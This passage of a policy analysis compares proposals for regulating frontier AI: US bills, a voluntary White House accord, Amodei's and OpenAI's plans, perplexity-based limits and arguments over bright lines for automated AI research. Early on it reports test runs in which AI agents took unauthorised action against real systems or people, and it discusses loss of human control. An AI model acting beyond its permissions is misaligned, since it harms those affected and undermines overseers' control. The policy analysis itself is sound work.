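Existing law offers little to build on outside the countries that develop frontier models. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU, none of which they count as home to a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions restricted uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

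Waiting for harm is a poor plan because harm can occur before a model is released. According to the same paper, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A rule that applies only once a company starts selling a model would come too late to prevent such events.

### Three bills in Congress

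*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have put forward. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
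| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or public use |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary licence. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters for AI research. Field and colleagues found that, of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves and only a fifth expected a public release.

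The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. But the draft permits such a ban and doesn't require one, so a later administration could stop using the power without asking Congress, as the Trump administration did when it told agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases in lending.

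Two other features would make it harder for one office to loosen the restrictions. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so those laws would survive if federal officials lost interest. This is a recent change for at least the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Victims could sue even if the regulator did nothing, although they would have to show what the model did and that it caused the harm.

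Government testers have an advantage over private ones, who may depend on AI companies for business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. But it would give one agency a great deal of control over how strict the tests are.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that pace continues, the models would improve as much in those 18 months as they would have in about three years at the old rate.

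None of the bills is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to give AI priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto any regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

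### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they have settled standards to check against.

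Auditors can help detect violations, but the accord leaves each company free to withdraw. The government could still pressure a company that left, since it buys AI and can restrict suppliers in other ways. The accord would then depend on what the sitting president wants from the companies, which may not be safety.

Amodei argued for binding law in his November essay. Even if most companies behaved safely, he wrote, a single one that didn't could endanger the public, which is the problem of the five suppliers. His plan would require:

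- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally;
- testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, with power to block training as well as release;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- a "speed limit" to prevent AI from improving itself without people; and
- some control over how fast AI advances across the industry.

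The speed limit could be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model helps build the next one. This is close to a bright line because days are easy to count, but somebody has to decide which models count as much more capable. A company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and never have to wait. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

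Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend). The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much further a company might go if its rivals had to do the same. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

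### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

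In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if the conditions for each step are demanding and someone outside the company checks them, because even a temporary limit can stop a company for years.

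OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. A lower number means better predictions. Researchers more often use "loss", the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 2.1 here.

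Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because companies are getting more out of the same computing power.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss: it misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Models learn to solve problems and write code in this second stage of training, and loss doesn't measure what it adds.

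Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. A real cap might slow progress even less, because companies would move money and staff into whatever it left out.

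Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect. The bigger weakness is that, as Kaplan describes the idea, each company would adopt the common limits individually and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Without an outside judge or a penalty, the limits would again depend on all five suppliers refusing.

### The case against bright lines

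AI researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. The study used Claude to sort the interviews by position and left out those without a clear view, so it is more useful for understanding the arguments than for estimating how many researchers held each position.

A precise limit may not match the danger. A forecaster told the interviewers, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. Companies can then stay below the line while the danger grows.

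A limit based on computing power may already be outdated. According to Schwab and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. If the state counts operations the same way, its definition leaves out some of the models it was probably written for.

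Regulators can reduce this problem by using several measures and letting outside evaluators rule that a company has crossed the line even if no single measure shows it. That brings back some of the judgment that a bright line was meant to remove. This may be worthwhile if the evaluators are independent, since a company can prepare for a known test more easily than for an inspector who can ask anything.

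Another objection is about timing. A researcher at a frontier company thought that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening, and a ban would have blocked useful progress for nothing. Someone else pointed out that a limit set too late is useless. Legislators can lift a limit they set too early, especially if they wrote down what evidence would justify lifting it. If they act too late, they may be unable to undo the effects of a system that has escaped human control. This reply assumes that loss of control is a real possibility, which some of the researchers doubted.

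Limits can also delay benefits. AI is already helping scientists find treatments for diseases, and slower progress could mean some patients die before a treatment arrives. How much people lose depends on what the limit covers. A ban on letting AI run AI research without human oversight would not stop a hospital from using models that exist today, but it would probably delay better ones. Supporters of such limits should admit this and argue that the limits are still justified.

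Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants to combine slower development at home with strict controls on chip sales to China and better protection against theft. That could allow time for safety work, but only while the American lead lasts, so a permanent limit would eventually need China's agreement.

Several researchers doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following the rules, and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian levels of surveillance. Monitoring five companies with on-site evaluators doesn't require that. Enforcement would become much harder if better methods let many more organisations train dangerous models with modest computing power.

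Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and how they used their most capable models internally, so that governments could respond as the technology developed. Detecting violations under any of the four designs would require that information. But when Anthropic reported in November that it had met its own threshold for AI research, it didn't have to stop anything. Disclosure protects people only if someone who reads the report is able and willing to act on it.
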